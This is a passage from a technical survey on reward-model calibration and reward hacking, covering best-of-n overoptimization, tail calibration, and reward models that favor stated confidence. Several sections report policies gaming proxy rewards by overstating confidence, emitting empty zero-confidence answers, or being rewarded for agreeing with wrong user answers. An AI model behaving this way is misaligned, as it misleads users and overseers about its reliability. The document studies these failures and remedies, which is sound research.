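Even a reward model that ranks every unequal pair correctly can have this fault. Suppose quality comes in whole steps, each worth one point, and the reward model adds a bias of up to half a point in either direction. A better answer always scores higher, but two equally good answers almost never score the same. Treating score gaps below some tolerance $\epsilon$ as ties only partly fixes this. If the bias is evenly spread over its range, discriminative ability between neighboring quality levels is $1 - \epsilon^2/2$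 and specificity is $\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$. Their average peaks at 5/6, when $\epsilon = 2/3$. Placing thresholds midway between quality levels and giving all answers between adjacent thresholds the same reward makes both measures perfect.

Because a developer doesn't know where the quality levels lie, the method scores each answer repeatedly with dropout, uses the variance of the scores to decide which answers belong together, and gives each group a single reward. It needs no further training of the reward model. On the part of RewardBench 2 that contains several correct answers per question, it consistently raised specificity but modestly reduced discriminative ability.

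The most direct evidence of hacking comes from a controlled experiment in which Viswanathan and colleagues mixed a reward for following instructions with a smaller, irrelevant reward for style. Policies trained on the raw mixture overdid the style and got worse at following instructions, while policies trained on grouped scores kept their performance. In a more realistic test, they trained policies with popular reward models and measured instruction following and mathematics. Policies trained on grouped scores never did significantly worse than those trained on raw scores, and often did much better.

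Grouping helps against biases that are small compared with real differences in quality. In the Wimbledon example, a threshold at −17 would give five of the six correct names the same reward, which removes most of the false signal, but Farah would still be in the lower group with the two wrong names. Because grouping never reverses the order of two scores, a bad answer with the highest score stays in the top group. The method also depends on dropout to identify unreliable differences. If the warning by Eisenstein and colleagues is right, dropout will show too little variance on answers far from the training data, and the method will treat a large scoring error as a real difference in quality.

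## Calibrating the top scores in best-of-n selection

When all members of an ensemble overrate the same answer, comparing their scores doesn't reveal the mistake, but gold labels for the highest-scoring answers can. These labels are especially useful in best-of-n because the policy stays the same, so a developer can sample answers once, measure how good the top-scoring ones are, and use the result to choose n.

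### Gold reward at each percentile

Replace each answer's score with its percentile $u$ among the policy's answers to the same prompt, and let $g(u)$ be the average gold reward of the answers at that percentile. The winner of best-of-n lies below percentile $u$ only if all $n$ answers do, which has probability $u^n$. The winner's percentile therefore has density $n u^{n-1}$, and its expected gold reward is

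$$V(n) = \int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\, g(u)\, du$$

The reward model affects this result only through $g$, which stays the same under any increasing transformation of the score. As $n$ grows, more of the weight falls on the top percentiles. With $n = 64$, the selected answer is in the top 1% by score 47% of the time.

Suppose $g(u) = u$ up to 0.9 and $g(u) = 0$ above that, so the reward model orders most answers correctly but gives its highest scores to worthless ones. The integral is then $\frac{n}{n+1} \times 0.9^{\,n+1}$.

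| $n$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gold reward | 0.405 | 0.486 | 0.492 | 0.472 | 0.344 | 0.157 | 0.001 |

Three samples are best, and sixteen are much worse than one. An accuracy test on random pairs would give little warning of this. If every answer is worth exactly $g(u)$, the reward model ranks 81% of pairs correctly and is wrong only when exactly one answer in the pair comes from the top tenth.

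Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, also work out what one more sample adds:

$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, dg(u)$$

An extra answer changes the selection only if it outscores the current winner, and the gold reward then changes by the difference in $g$ between their percentiles. The factor $u^n(1-u)$ is the probability that percentile $u$ lies between them. It is largest at $u = n/(n+1)$, so the effect of going from 3 samples to 4 depends mostly on $g$ around the 75th percentile, and the effect of going from 99 to 100 depends mostly on $g$ around the 99th. In the example, adding the fourth sample raises the gold reward by 0.046 because of the rising part of $g$ and lowers it by 0.066 because of the drop at 0.9.

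### How many peaks

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) claim that the expected gold reward has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. It would then rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise (which they call "reward grokking"), or fall steadily, depending only on whether $g$ rises or falls at its two ends. If the claim holds, a developer who has found a peak knows that there is no better one at larger $n$.

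The theorem assumes only that the gold reward is bounded and nonnegative, which is too weak. The function $g(u) = u - u^{10} + u^{100}$ meets these conditions and rises at both ends. The theorem predicts that its expected value will improve steadily with $n$, but it rises to 0.553 at $n = 4$, falls to 0.449 at $n = 30$ and rises again to 0.581 at $n = 100$. The proof relies on a result about averaging a fixed function with changing weights, but applies it to a function that itself changes with $n$.

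Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of gold reward against $n$ has no more turning points than $g$ has. If $g$ never falls, more samples never lower the gold reward. If $g$ rises to a single peak and then falls, so does the gold reward, and a developer can stop at the first $n$ where another sample brings no gain. An average over many prompts may have more than one peak even if each prompt has only one, because easy prompts may peak at one percentile and hard prompts at another.

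### Softer selection and HedgeTune

Best-of-n always takes the top answer. Soft best-of-n instead picks answer $i$ from the $n$ samples with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

Soft best-of-n picks at random when $\lambda = 0$ and becomes ordinary best-of-n when $\lambda$ is very large. If $n$ is large, the distribution of the selected response is close to the exponential tilt that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for. In the example, with percentiles as the scores $r_i$ and very many samples, soft best-of-n reaches a gold reward of 0.460 at a $\lambda$ of about 2.6, whereas ordinary best-of-n would fall to almost zero. This is still below the 0.492 that best-of-3 reaches.

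Soft best-of-n has two settings, $n$ and $\lambda$. Khalaf and colleagues propose an alternative, best-of-Poisson, with only one setting, $\mu$. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. If the scores are percentiles, the result is nearly the same as the exponential tilt. At the same average score, its KL divergence from the reference policy exceeds the tilt's by at most 0.007 nats. A developer can therefore approximate policies trained with different KL penalties without training any of them.

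The exponential tilt gives the highest proxy reward for a given KL divergence, but not necessarily the highest gold reward. In the example, best-of-Poisson reaches a peak gold reward of 0.466 with an average of 2.9 samples. It does worse than best-of-3 because it sometimes draws only one answer and sometimes draws so many that a worthless one scores highest.

HedgeTune, the tuning method in the same paper, chooses the setting from a one-time set of answers that have both proxy and gold scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, estimates $g$, and looks for the point where the gold reward stops changing. For best-of-n, treating $n$ as continuous, the condition is

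$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0$$

In the example, the solution is $n = 2.62$, which rounds to the correct answer of 3. But troughs also satisfy the condition, so with the three-term $g$ above, a search could settle near $n = 26$, where the gold reward is lowest before the second rise. Computing the expected gold reward for every $n$ of interest and choosing the $n$ with the highest reward avoids this with little extra computation.

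Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, written by a small Pythia model. They used one reward model's scores as the gold reward and built a proxy that agreed with it except at the top, where they reversed the order. They then measured the share of selected summaries that beat a random one by at least 10% in gold reward. This share rose and then fell for both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, and HedgeTune found the peak. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n at roughly 50 samples or more.

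The second experiment used the setup of Coste and colleagues. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, with either correct labels or 25% of the labels flipped, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Reward hacking was more pronounced with flipped labels and with less training data. When hacking occurred, a well-chosen $\lambda$ reached the same peak gold reward as the best $n$, and the gold reward then stayed nearly flat as $n$ grew. In some runs the gold reward fell from the start, so picking an answer at random was best. In others it fell or stayed flat before rising at large $n$.

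These runs are better evidence that a good setting exists than that a developer could find it in practice. The gold reward was itself a model, so collecting 10 million gold scores was feasible. HedgeTune was also numerically unstable for soft best-of-n, and the claim of a single peak does not cover that method.

The same labels could also be used to re-rank the answers. HedgeTune keeps their order and adjusts only how strongly to select. A developer who knows $g$ could give each answer the value $g(u)$ and pick the highest. In the example, this means ignoring the top tenth and taking the best of the rest, which raises the expected gold reward of best-of-16 from 0.157 to 0.841. This is value calibration with a map that decreases at the top. It would need a good estimate of each answer's percentile, and it would pick worse answers on any prompt whose highest-scoring answers really are the best.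 Lowering $n$ gives up most of the possible gain but depends less on knowing exactly where $g$ starts to fall.

### Measuring tail calibration

Gui and colleagues test the link between calibration and reward hacking most directly. They ask whether gold labels for the top scores can predict if best-of-n will fail, and at which $n$. Their measure, the tail excess, is the average gold reward of the answers above percentile $\tau$ minus the average $\bar g$ of all answers:

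$$\mathcal{T}_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau} \int_\tau^1 \big(g(u) - \bar g\big)\, du$$

A negative value means a random pick from the top-scoring answers is worse than a random pick from all the answers. Tail calibration is closest to value calibration, but it compares gold rewards with each other rather than with the scores, so it applies even when a reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero and scale. Tail calibration only tests the scores and does not adjust them.

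The tail excess depends on the top fraction used to compute it. In the example, it is −0.405 for the top 10% and +0.020 for the top 20%. The right fraction depends on the planned $n$, since best-of-n selects mostly from the top $1/n$ of answers. A positive excess doesn't rule out overoptimization. If $g$ rises to 0.8 and then drops to 0.6 at the very top, against an overall average of 0.5, raising $n$ far enough lowers the gold reward even though the tail excess stays positive.

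The theoretical part of the paper assumes a bounded gold reward and, at first, noise that is independent of quality. Under these assumptions, normal noise never makes the gold reward decline as $n$ grows. With Laplace noise, whose tails fall off exponentially, the gold reward levels off. If half the answers are correct, a correct answer scores one point higher than an incorrect one, and the noise has scale 1, the share of selected answers that are correct approaches 73%. Heavy-tailed noise eventually brings the gold reward back to that of a random answer, similar to the theorem by Kwa and colleagues. The gold reward peaks at a smaller $n$ when the tail is heavier. For Student's t noise with 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, the best $n$ is 5, 11 and 22 to 24 respectively, and the amount of noise hardly changes these numbers.

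Even normally distributed noise can do worse than that if the amount of noise varies with answer quality. The most extreme scores then come from the quality level with the noisiest scores, whether those answers are good or bad. If the worst answers have the noisiest scores, best-of-n selection approaches choosing the worst answers as n grows.

Simulations with up to 512 samples agreed with the theory. In the setting with the heaviest tails, raising the correlation between proxy and gold reward from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in gold reward from $n = 12$ to $n = 32$ and reduced the drop after it from 0.50 to 0.30. A more accurate reward model delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In another simulation, where the worst answers had the noisiest scores, the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but gold reward still fell by 0.60 after its peak, on a scale about 3.5 points wide.

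### The masked and shuffled questions

To test real reward models, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 grade-school problems. Three Skywork reward models and one from Tülu 3 scored the same answers twice, once with the question and once without. Only one of the 16 combinations of reward model, problem set and scoring method showed a statistically supported decline in the share of correct winners as $n$ grew. When the Tülu model scored competition answers without the question, that share peaked at $n = 4$ and was 6.0 percentage points lower at $n = 256$ (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8).

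Removing the question also changed the format, leaving the answer alone in the user's message, where the question would normally be. The missing question seems the obvious cause, but the format change could also have contributed. Two controls kept the normal format. One replaced every question with a fixed placeholder, and the other paired each answer with the question from a different problem. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly, the tail excess for the top 1% of answers, the best $n$, and the loss from the best $n$ to $n = 256$.

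| Reward model and input | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess (points) | Best $n$ | Loss by $n = 256$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu, question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| Tülu, answer only | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Tülu, masked question | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 |
| Tülu, shuffled question | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 |
| Skywork 4B, question and answer | 81.2% | +8.4 | 256 | none |
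| Skywork 4B, answer only | 79.9% | +10.1 | 256 | none |
| Skywork 4B, masked question | 79.2% | +8.9 | 256 | none |
| Skywork 4B, shuffled question | 63.9% | +0.5 | 8 | 2.3 |

Only the 6.0-point loss in the table can't be explained by chance. The Tülu model did nearly as well with a masked question as with the real one, so the change of format probably caused much of the failure. In the failing condition, the answers it scored highest less often contained a marked final answer and were somewhat shorter than the others, which rules out a simple preference for longer answers.

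The tail excess was negative in the only condition with a clear decline and positive in all the others. This is the expected pattern, but it is based on a single failure, which occurred because the researchers gave the reward model an unusual input. The Tülu model's ranking accuracy was also lowest in that condition, so these data don't show whether tail excess or ranking accuracy is the better warning sign.

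### Failures on programming tasks

In a larger test, Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge, short Python programs (MBPP+), and instruction following. They used the public answers from Preference Proxy Evaluations, which include 32 answers per prompt from four language models of 2024. For each prompt, they compared the share of correct answers among the four with the highest scores to the share among all 32.

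Of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, six had a negative tail excess, and all six were on the Python programs.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess (points) | Best $n$ | Loss by $n = 32$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
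| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Four of these reward models did worse than chance on these programs, ranking fewer than half the pairs correctly, and their selections got worse from the second sample on. The data supported a rise and then a fall in selection quality, the pattern usually called overoptimization, only for Eurus-7B. A reward model that is good overall and bad only at the top, the case that makes tail calibration interesting, appears in the simulations but hardly at all in these data.

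The incorrect programs with top scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, more often defined the requested function and included a description of it, and more often came with explanatory text. They less often contained examples or checks. These are correlations, and the researchers did not edit programs to test which features raise the score.

### Whether the measure predicts failure

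To test the measure as a forecast, Gui and colleagues split the prompts of each combination into two halves. If the tail excess on one half was negative, they found the number of samples, from 1 to 32, that worked best on that half and used it as the cap for the other half. Otherwise they kept all 32 samples. They then swapped the halves, for a total of 130 tests. In nine tests, the number chosen on one half gave a clear gain on the other.

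The tail excess identified these nine tests with an area under the ROC curve of 0.983. This is the chance that a randomly chosen test with a gain gets a more alarming value than one without, so guessing would score 0.5. Plain ranking accuracy scored 0.972, a difference that could be due to chance. The spread of the top scores, which needs no gold labels, scored 0.355, worse than guessing.

Averaged over all 65 combinations, the caps raised the share of correct winners by 0.85 points compared with best-of-32. Nearly all of this came from the six combinations in the table, where the average gain was 9.2 points. Soft best-of-n on percentiles, with its $\lambda$ also chosen on the other half, gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 on those six. The cap's practical advantage is that a developer who learns that $n = 1$ is best can stop generating the other 31 answers.

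Tail calibration predicts hacking in best-of-n, but on this evidence a developer who already measures ranking accuracy separately for each task would have spotted the same problems. The percentile curve also shows the number of samples at which these problems start. Ranking accuracy cannot show this, because many different curves give the same accuracy.

### Tuning the weights of several models

A small set of gold labels can also determine how much to trust each of several models. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, pool language models and reward models by adding up their weighted scores. (SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool".) A reward model contributes its score $s_i(y)$ for an answer $y$, and a language model contributes the log-probability it gives the answer. Model 1 writes $n$ candidates, and the method picks one with probability proportional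 to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i \omega_i\, s_i(y) - s_1(y)\Big)$$

The last term compensates for the candidates already coming from model 1. The algorithm starts with equal weights and adjusts the $\omega_i$ step by step to raise the average gold reward of the picks on a calibration set. Weights can become negative, so a model that is reliably wrong still provides useful information. With one language model whose weight is fixed at 1 and one reward model whose weight can't be negative, this is essentially HedgeTune for soft best-of-n.

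The first experiment used multiple-choice science questions with images. Wang and colleagues combined a vision-language model, which answered 63.4% of the questions correctly alone, with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. They tuned two weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. Relying only on the reward model greatly reduced accuracy when the reward model was inaccurate. With tuned weights, accuracy fell only to about the level of the vision-language model. When the reward model's accuracy was below 40%, roughly the level of guessing, its weight became negative and the combined accuracy rose again.

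In the second experiment, four small language models judged one another's solutions to grade-school math problems. The researchers tuned the weights on 200 problems and tested on 1,119, with 20 to 200 candidates per problem. The pool columns use the answer with the highest pooled score.

| Model that wrote the answers | One answer | Best competing best-of-n | Pool, equal weights | Pool, tuned weights |
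|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 55.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 71.6% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Tuning the weights improved on equal weights by 5 to 10 points for the three weaker models and made no difference for the strongest. Much of the gain presumably comes from identifying which models to trust. For answers from Gemma or Qwen2, tuning gave Phi-3.5-mini by far the largest weight.

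Neither experiment tests the top scores very hard. The science questions have at most five possible answers, too few for a rare overrated one to be likely to turn up, and the artificial reward model makes its errors at random. The mathematics experiment has no learned reward model. The results show that 200 labeled problems are enough to set a few weights, but they don't show that tuned weights would still work when selecting from thousands of answers.

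### Adjusting to the shape of the scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use the distribution of scores instead of gold labels at selection time. They show theoretically that bold selection, as in best-of-n, works well when the tails are light, because a very high score then often marks an unusually good answer, but that cautious selection is better when the tails are heavy. Their method estimates how heavy the upper tail is with the Hill estimator, which is computed from the largest values in a sample. It then uses the Tsallis divergence, an adjustable family of measures that includes the KL divergence, to choose a rule between bold and cautious. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences, for a range of policies and reward models.

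A weakness of this approach is that the distribution of scores doesn't show whether the high ones are deserved. A few excellent answers among many poor ones also produce a heavy tail. Taking the exponential of normally distributed scores makes them heavy-tailed too, even though best-of-n still picks the same answers. In experiments by Gui and colleagues, the spread of top scores gave poor forecasts, which is consistent with this weakness, but the spread is a cruder statistic than the Hill estimator. They could not test Best-of-Tails itself because the public data lack the normalized scores it requires.

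### The cost of labels at the top

HedgeTune and tail calibration need gold labels for the highest-scoring answers, which are rare. With $K$ labeled answers per prompt, a developer can estimate the gold reward of best-of-$n$ for every $n$ up to $K$ by averaging over all the ways to draw $n$ answers from the pool. The top-ranked answer then has weight $n/K$. At $n = K$, the estimate depends on only one answer per prompt, however large $K$ is.

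The pool offers no assurance beyond $K$, because overrated answers too rare to appear in it can still win when $n$ is large, as in the earlier example of one worthless answer in 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove that no curve measured up to some $n$ can rule out a later decline, and they warn against extrapolating a rising curve.

Developers can save labels by first scoring the answers with the reward model. To check best-of-100 on 400 prompts, they could generate and score 40,000 answers, then get gold labels only for each prompt's highest-scoring answer and one random answer. If about half of the labeled answers are correct, these 800 labels measure the difference between best-of-100 and a random answer with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A loss of six points, as in the Tülu experiment, could still be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about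 5,000 prompts and 10,000 labels, which is easy if a program can check the answers but expensive if experts have to read them.

The results also apply only to the policy that wrote the answers. On the Python programs, the tail excess of Eurus-7B was +13.0 points for answers by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 for answers by Claude 3 Haiku. The tail excess of the other five reward models in the table of failures also changed sign between policies. A limit on $n$ chosen for a mixture of policies can therefore be too strict for some of them and too loose for others. A developer who replaces or retrains the policy also has to sample and label new answers.

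Replacing the reward model is cheaper if every answer in the pool has a label, because the answers' gold rewards stay the same and only their percentiles change. If the developer saved money by labeling only the answers the old reward model scored highest, the answers the new one scores highest may have no labels.

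## Reward models that favor confident answers

Gold labels can show that a reward model misjudges its top-scoring answers, but not which feature it overrates or what a policy would learn from it. Researchers have traced one such feature, stated confidence, from the reward model into the trained policy. For example, a chatbot asked to state its confidence can end an answer with "Confidence: 9". Writing a 9 is no harder than writing a 4, so a reward model that gives extra points for the higher number encourages reward hacking.

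Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, first compared public language models from before and after preference training. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after every answer on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The models from before preference training gave a wide range of ratings, while the two from after it, one trained with PPO and one with DPO, mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale.

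A calibrated reward model does not guarantee that a policy's stated confidence is calibrated. The reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match annotators' choices between answers, while the policy's stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Preference datasets rarely contain answers with a stated confidence, so a reward model can match annotators perfectly on ordinary pairs and still reward unwarranted confidence when a policy starts to state it.

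### One answer, two confidence scores

To isolate the bias, Leng and colleagues took the nearly 3,000 answer pairs in RewardBench, added an instruction to state a confidence level, and appended random numbers to the answers, from 0 to 3 for low confidence and from 7 to 10 for high. The cleanest comparison scores the rejected answer of a pair twice, once with a low number and once with a high one. The text is otherwise identical, so answer quality cannot explain a difference in score. If anything, high confidence should lower the score, since the rejected answer is the worse of the pair.

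The table gives results for two reward models and for Tulu 2, a policy trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a score for each answer.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Llama-3 reward model | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer beats rejected answer, no confidence stated | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Rejected answer: high confidence beats low | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| Chosen answer: high confidence beats low | 97% | 97% | 60% |
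| Chosen answer with low confidence beats rejected answer with high | 41% | 48% | 64% |

ArmoRM scored the confident version of a rejected answer higher in 2,598 of 2,972 cases. Adding misleading confidence scores to both answers in a pair cut its ranking accuracy from 92% to 41%, which is below chance. That drop is less clear evidence of bias, since a good answer followed by a confidence score of 2 out of 10 is arguably less useful to a reader. Tulu 2 had the same bias, but it was much weaker.

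### PPO-M: retraining the reward model

The first remedy, PPO-M, fine-tunes an existing reward model before policy training begins. Leng and colleagues took roughly 2,500 pairs from each of a dozen public preference datasets. If a dataset graded its answers, they kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality. In mathematics data, for instance, both answers in a close pair may be correct, and the reward model should not penalize confidence in either.

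Each answer then gets a version with a random high number and one with a random low number. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log \text{sigmoid}\big(r(c, \text{high}) - r(c, \text{low})\big) - \log \text{sigmoid}\big(r(d, \text{low}) - r(d, \text{high})\big)$$

where $c$ is the chosen and $d$ the rejected answer. Suppose high confidence raises the score of the chosen answer from 1.2 to 2.0 and that of the rejected answer from 0.4 to 1.0. The first term is then 0.37 and the second 1.04, so training mostly pushes down the score of the confident rejected answer.

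The loss never compares two different answers, and the Llama-3 reward model's ranking accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed, from 83% to 82%. The model now scored the high-confidence version above the low-confidence one for 38% of rejected answers, down from 94%, but also for only 64% of chosen answers, down from 97%. It no longer had a blanket bias toward confidence, but it scored the appropriate confidence level higher only a little over 60% of the time for both chosen and rejected answers.

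This training also does not teach the reward model that a confidence score of 7 should mean a 70% chance of being right, because the loss treats all scores from 7 to 10 simply as high. If answers of a given kind are chosen in a share $p$ of cases, the loss is lowest when high confidence earns $\log(p/(1-p))$ points more than low confidence, which is 0.41 points for $p = 0.6$. This difference is positive whenever $p > 0.5$, so a policy that maximizes this reward would state high confidence whenever its answer is more likely than not to be the better one.

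### PPO-C: adjusting the reward during training

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. When a policy states a confidence, the program removes the number and scores the bare answer, so the number cannot influence the reward model. It then compares the score $\hat r$ with a running average $m$ of past scores and pays

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - m)(s - 0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. After each batch, the new $m$ is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's average score.

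With $m = 1$, an answer that scores 3 receives a reward of 4.6 if the policy states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.8 if it states 0.2. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.6 at 0.2. Stating higher confidence therefore raises the reward for answers that score above average and lowers it for those that score below.

At $s = 0$ the formula reduces to $r = m$, so a policy that states zero confidence receives the running average whatever it writes. In principle, the policy could state zero on a hard prompt and stop trying to answer well, though only a quarter of the single-turn prompts in the experiment asked for confidence. The reward is also linear in $s$, so the best confidence to state is always 0 or 1, even when 0.7 would be accurate. Finally, the average pools all prompts, although scores for different prompts have no common zero. If a prompt's scores all happened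 to be high, the policy would learn to state high confidence on that prompt whether or not its answers were good.

### What changed in the policies

Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,480 prompts and tested them on six sets of questions, from grade-school mathematics to professional knowledge. The table shows averages over the six sets for Llama, which reasoned step by step before answering. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, here measures how well stated confidence separates correct from incorrect answers (0.5 is chance). MT-Bench and Arena-Hard measure the general quality of chatbot answers.

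| Training | ECE | Accuracy | AUROC | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 34.8% | 58.3% | 0.57 | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| PPO | 29.8% | 64.4% | 0.58 | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 34.8% | 63.9% | 0.54 | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| PPO-M | 25.6% | 66.1% | 0.57 | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| PPO-C | 20.8% | 65.8% | 0.58 | 7.87 | 13.7 |

PPO with confidence prompts and PPO-M used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model, so comparing them is the best test of whether the reward model's bias reaches the policy. If the policies were overconfident throughout, their average stated confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. By that calculation, it was 93% before PPO, 99% after PPO with the original reward model and 92% after PPO-M, so the policy did learn to exploit the bias.

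Ordinary PPO, without prompts for confidence, raised average confidence only to 94%. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell because accuracy rose by six points. Preference training did not make Llama's calibration worse on every measure, contrary to what Leng and colleagues' summary of their results suggests.

PPO-M and PPO-C both lowered ECE without hurting accuracy. Llama's AUROC was no better than after ordinary PPO, so much of its ECE improvement came from lower stated confidence overall and little from better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Mistral's AUROC did improve, from 0.56 to about 0.60, and its ECE fell from 33.7% with PPO to 27.2% with PPO-M and 29.6% with PPO-C. General answer quality stayed close to that of PPO, with small differences in both directions.

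The policies were still considerably overconfident. Without step-by-step reasoning, the Llama policies solved only about 11% of the grade-school mathematics problems, but their average stated confidence, calculated by the same addition, was 99% after PPO, 96% after PPO-M and 91% after PPO-C.

The two terms of the PPO-M loss can also be added to the usual DPO loss. Doing so lowered Mistral's average ECE with step-by-step reasoning from 32.9% to 18.4% and raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.66. Ordinary DPO on the same chosen and rejected answers lowered ECE to 24.1%, so more than half of the reduction came from the additional data.

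### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

A policy can also become overconfident because developers reward it for pleasing users. Sahoo (2026) tried to produce this effect in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. The training prompts stated a wrong answer to a trivia question and asked the model to agree. The reward was +1 for agreement, −1 for contradiction and +0.2 for anything else, plus up to 0.5 for words such as "definitely". Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B on this reward with GRPO for 750 steps, then compared it with the original model and with a version fine-tuned on 3,000 correct trivia answers.

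The calibration test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. ECE was 9.7% for the original model, 9.9% for the version trained on correct answers and 10.3% for the one rewarded for agreement. If rewarding agreement made no real difference, gaps at least this large would still arise by chance about 40% of the time (p = 0.38 against the original model and 0.41 against the version trained on correct answers). The experiment found no collapse, despite the paper's title. Sahoo uses the term for a state the trend might lead to, and calls the effect directional but not significant.

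The incentive may have been too weak to produce a clear effect. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The reward also relied on matching words. A reply such as "Keanu Reeves is an actor, so the answer must be Degas" contains the planted name and none of the listed disagreement words. Under the published rule, it would count as agreement and earn the full point. A policy could therefore earn much of the reward while politely correcting the user.

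The test also measured the probabilities the model assigned to options A to D when no user had suggested an answer. These are separate from stated confidence, since a policy can learn to write "definitely" without changing them.

Sahoo then recalibrated all three models with matrix scaling, which multiplies the logarithms of the four option probabilities by a fitted 4-by-4 matrix and adds four constants. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change which option comes first, for instance by correcting a model's lean towards the letter A. Sahoo fitted the scaling on 200 questions and tested it on the other 800. The ECE of the model rewarded for agreement fell from 10.7% to 4.2%, and its accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.3%. The original model's ECE fell from 10.1% to 6.0%, and the version trained on correct answers ended at 3.7%. Sahoo interprets the half-point gap between 4.2% and 3.7% as damage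 that recalibration cannot remove, but the confidence intervals in the main test were about five points wide, and the model rewarded for agreement ended up better calibrated than the original.

### A penalty that pays for overclaiming

To prevent such damage, Sahoo suggests subtracting the absolute gap between confidence and correctness from the reward, with correctness counted as 1 or 0. This penalty gives the model an incentive to misreport its confidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the table compares the average penalty under this rule with the average under the squared gap, known as the Brier score.

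| Stated confidence | Average absolute gap | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 85% | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Claiming certainty costs 0.30 in absolute terms, because the answer is wrong 30% of the time and the gap is then 1. The honest 70% costs 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. For a true probability $p$ and a stated confidence $q$, the two averages are

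$$p + (1 - 2p)\,q \qquad \text{and} \qquad (q - p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The absolute penalty is linear in $q$, so it is lowest at $q = 100\%$ when $p$ is above one half and at $q = 0\%$ when $p$ is below one half. The squared penalty is lowest at $q = p$.

A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the true probability, no stated probability $q$ has a better expected score than the true one, and strictly proper if every other stated probability has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, as is the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of $-\log q$ for a correct answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for an incorrect one. Neither the absolute gap nor the reward in PPO-C is proper.

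### Training with the squared penalty

Under a proper scoring rule, a model does best by stating its true confidence in a given answer, but a language model also chooses the answer. With the squared penalty alone, it can minimize its penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they took a policy already trained to answer questions correctly and continued its training with only the squared penalty. It soon produced empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, for an accuracy of 0% and an ECE of 0%.

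Their own method, RLCR, therefore adds a point for a correct answer:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the honest confidence earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36, one with a 30% chance 0.09 and a deliberately wrong one nothing. The policy thus does best to choose its most probable answer and state its true probability.

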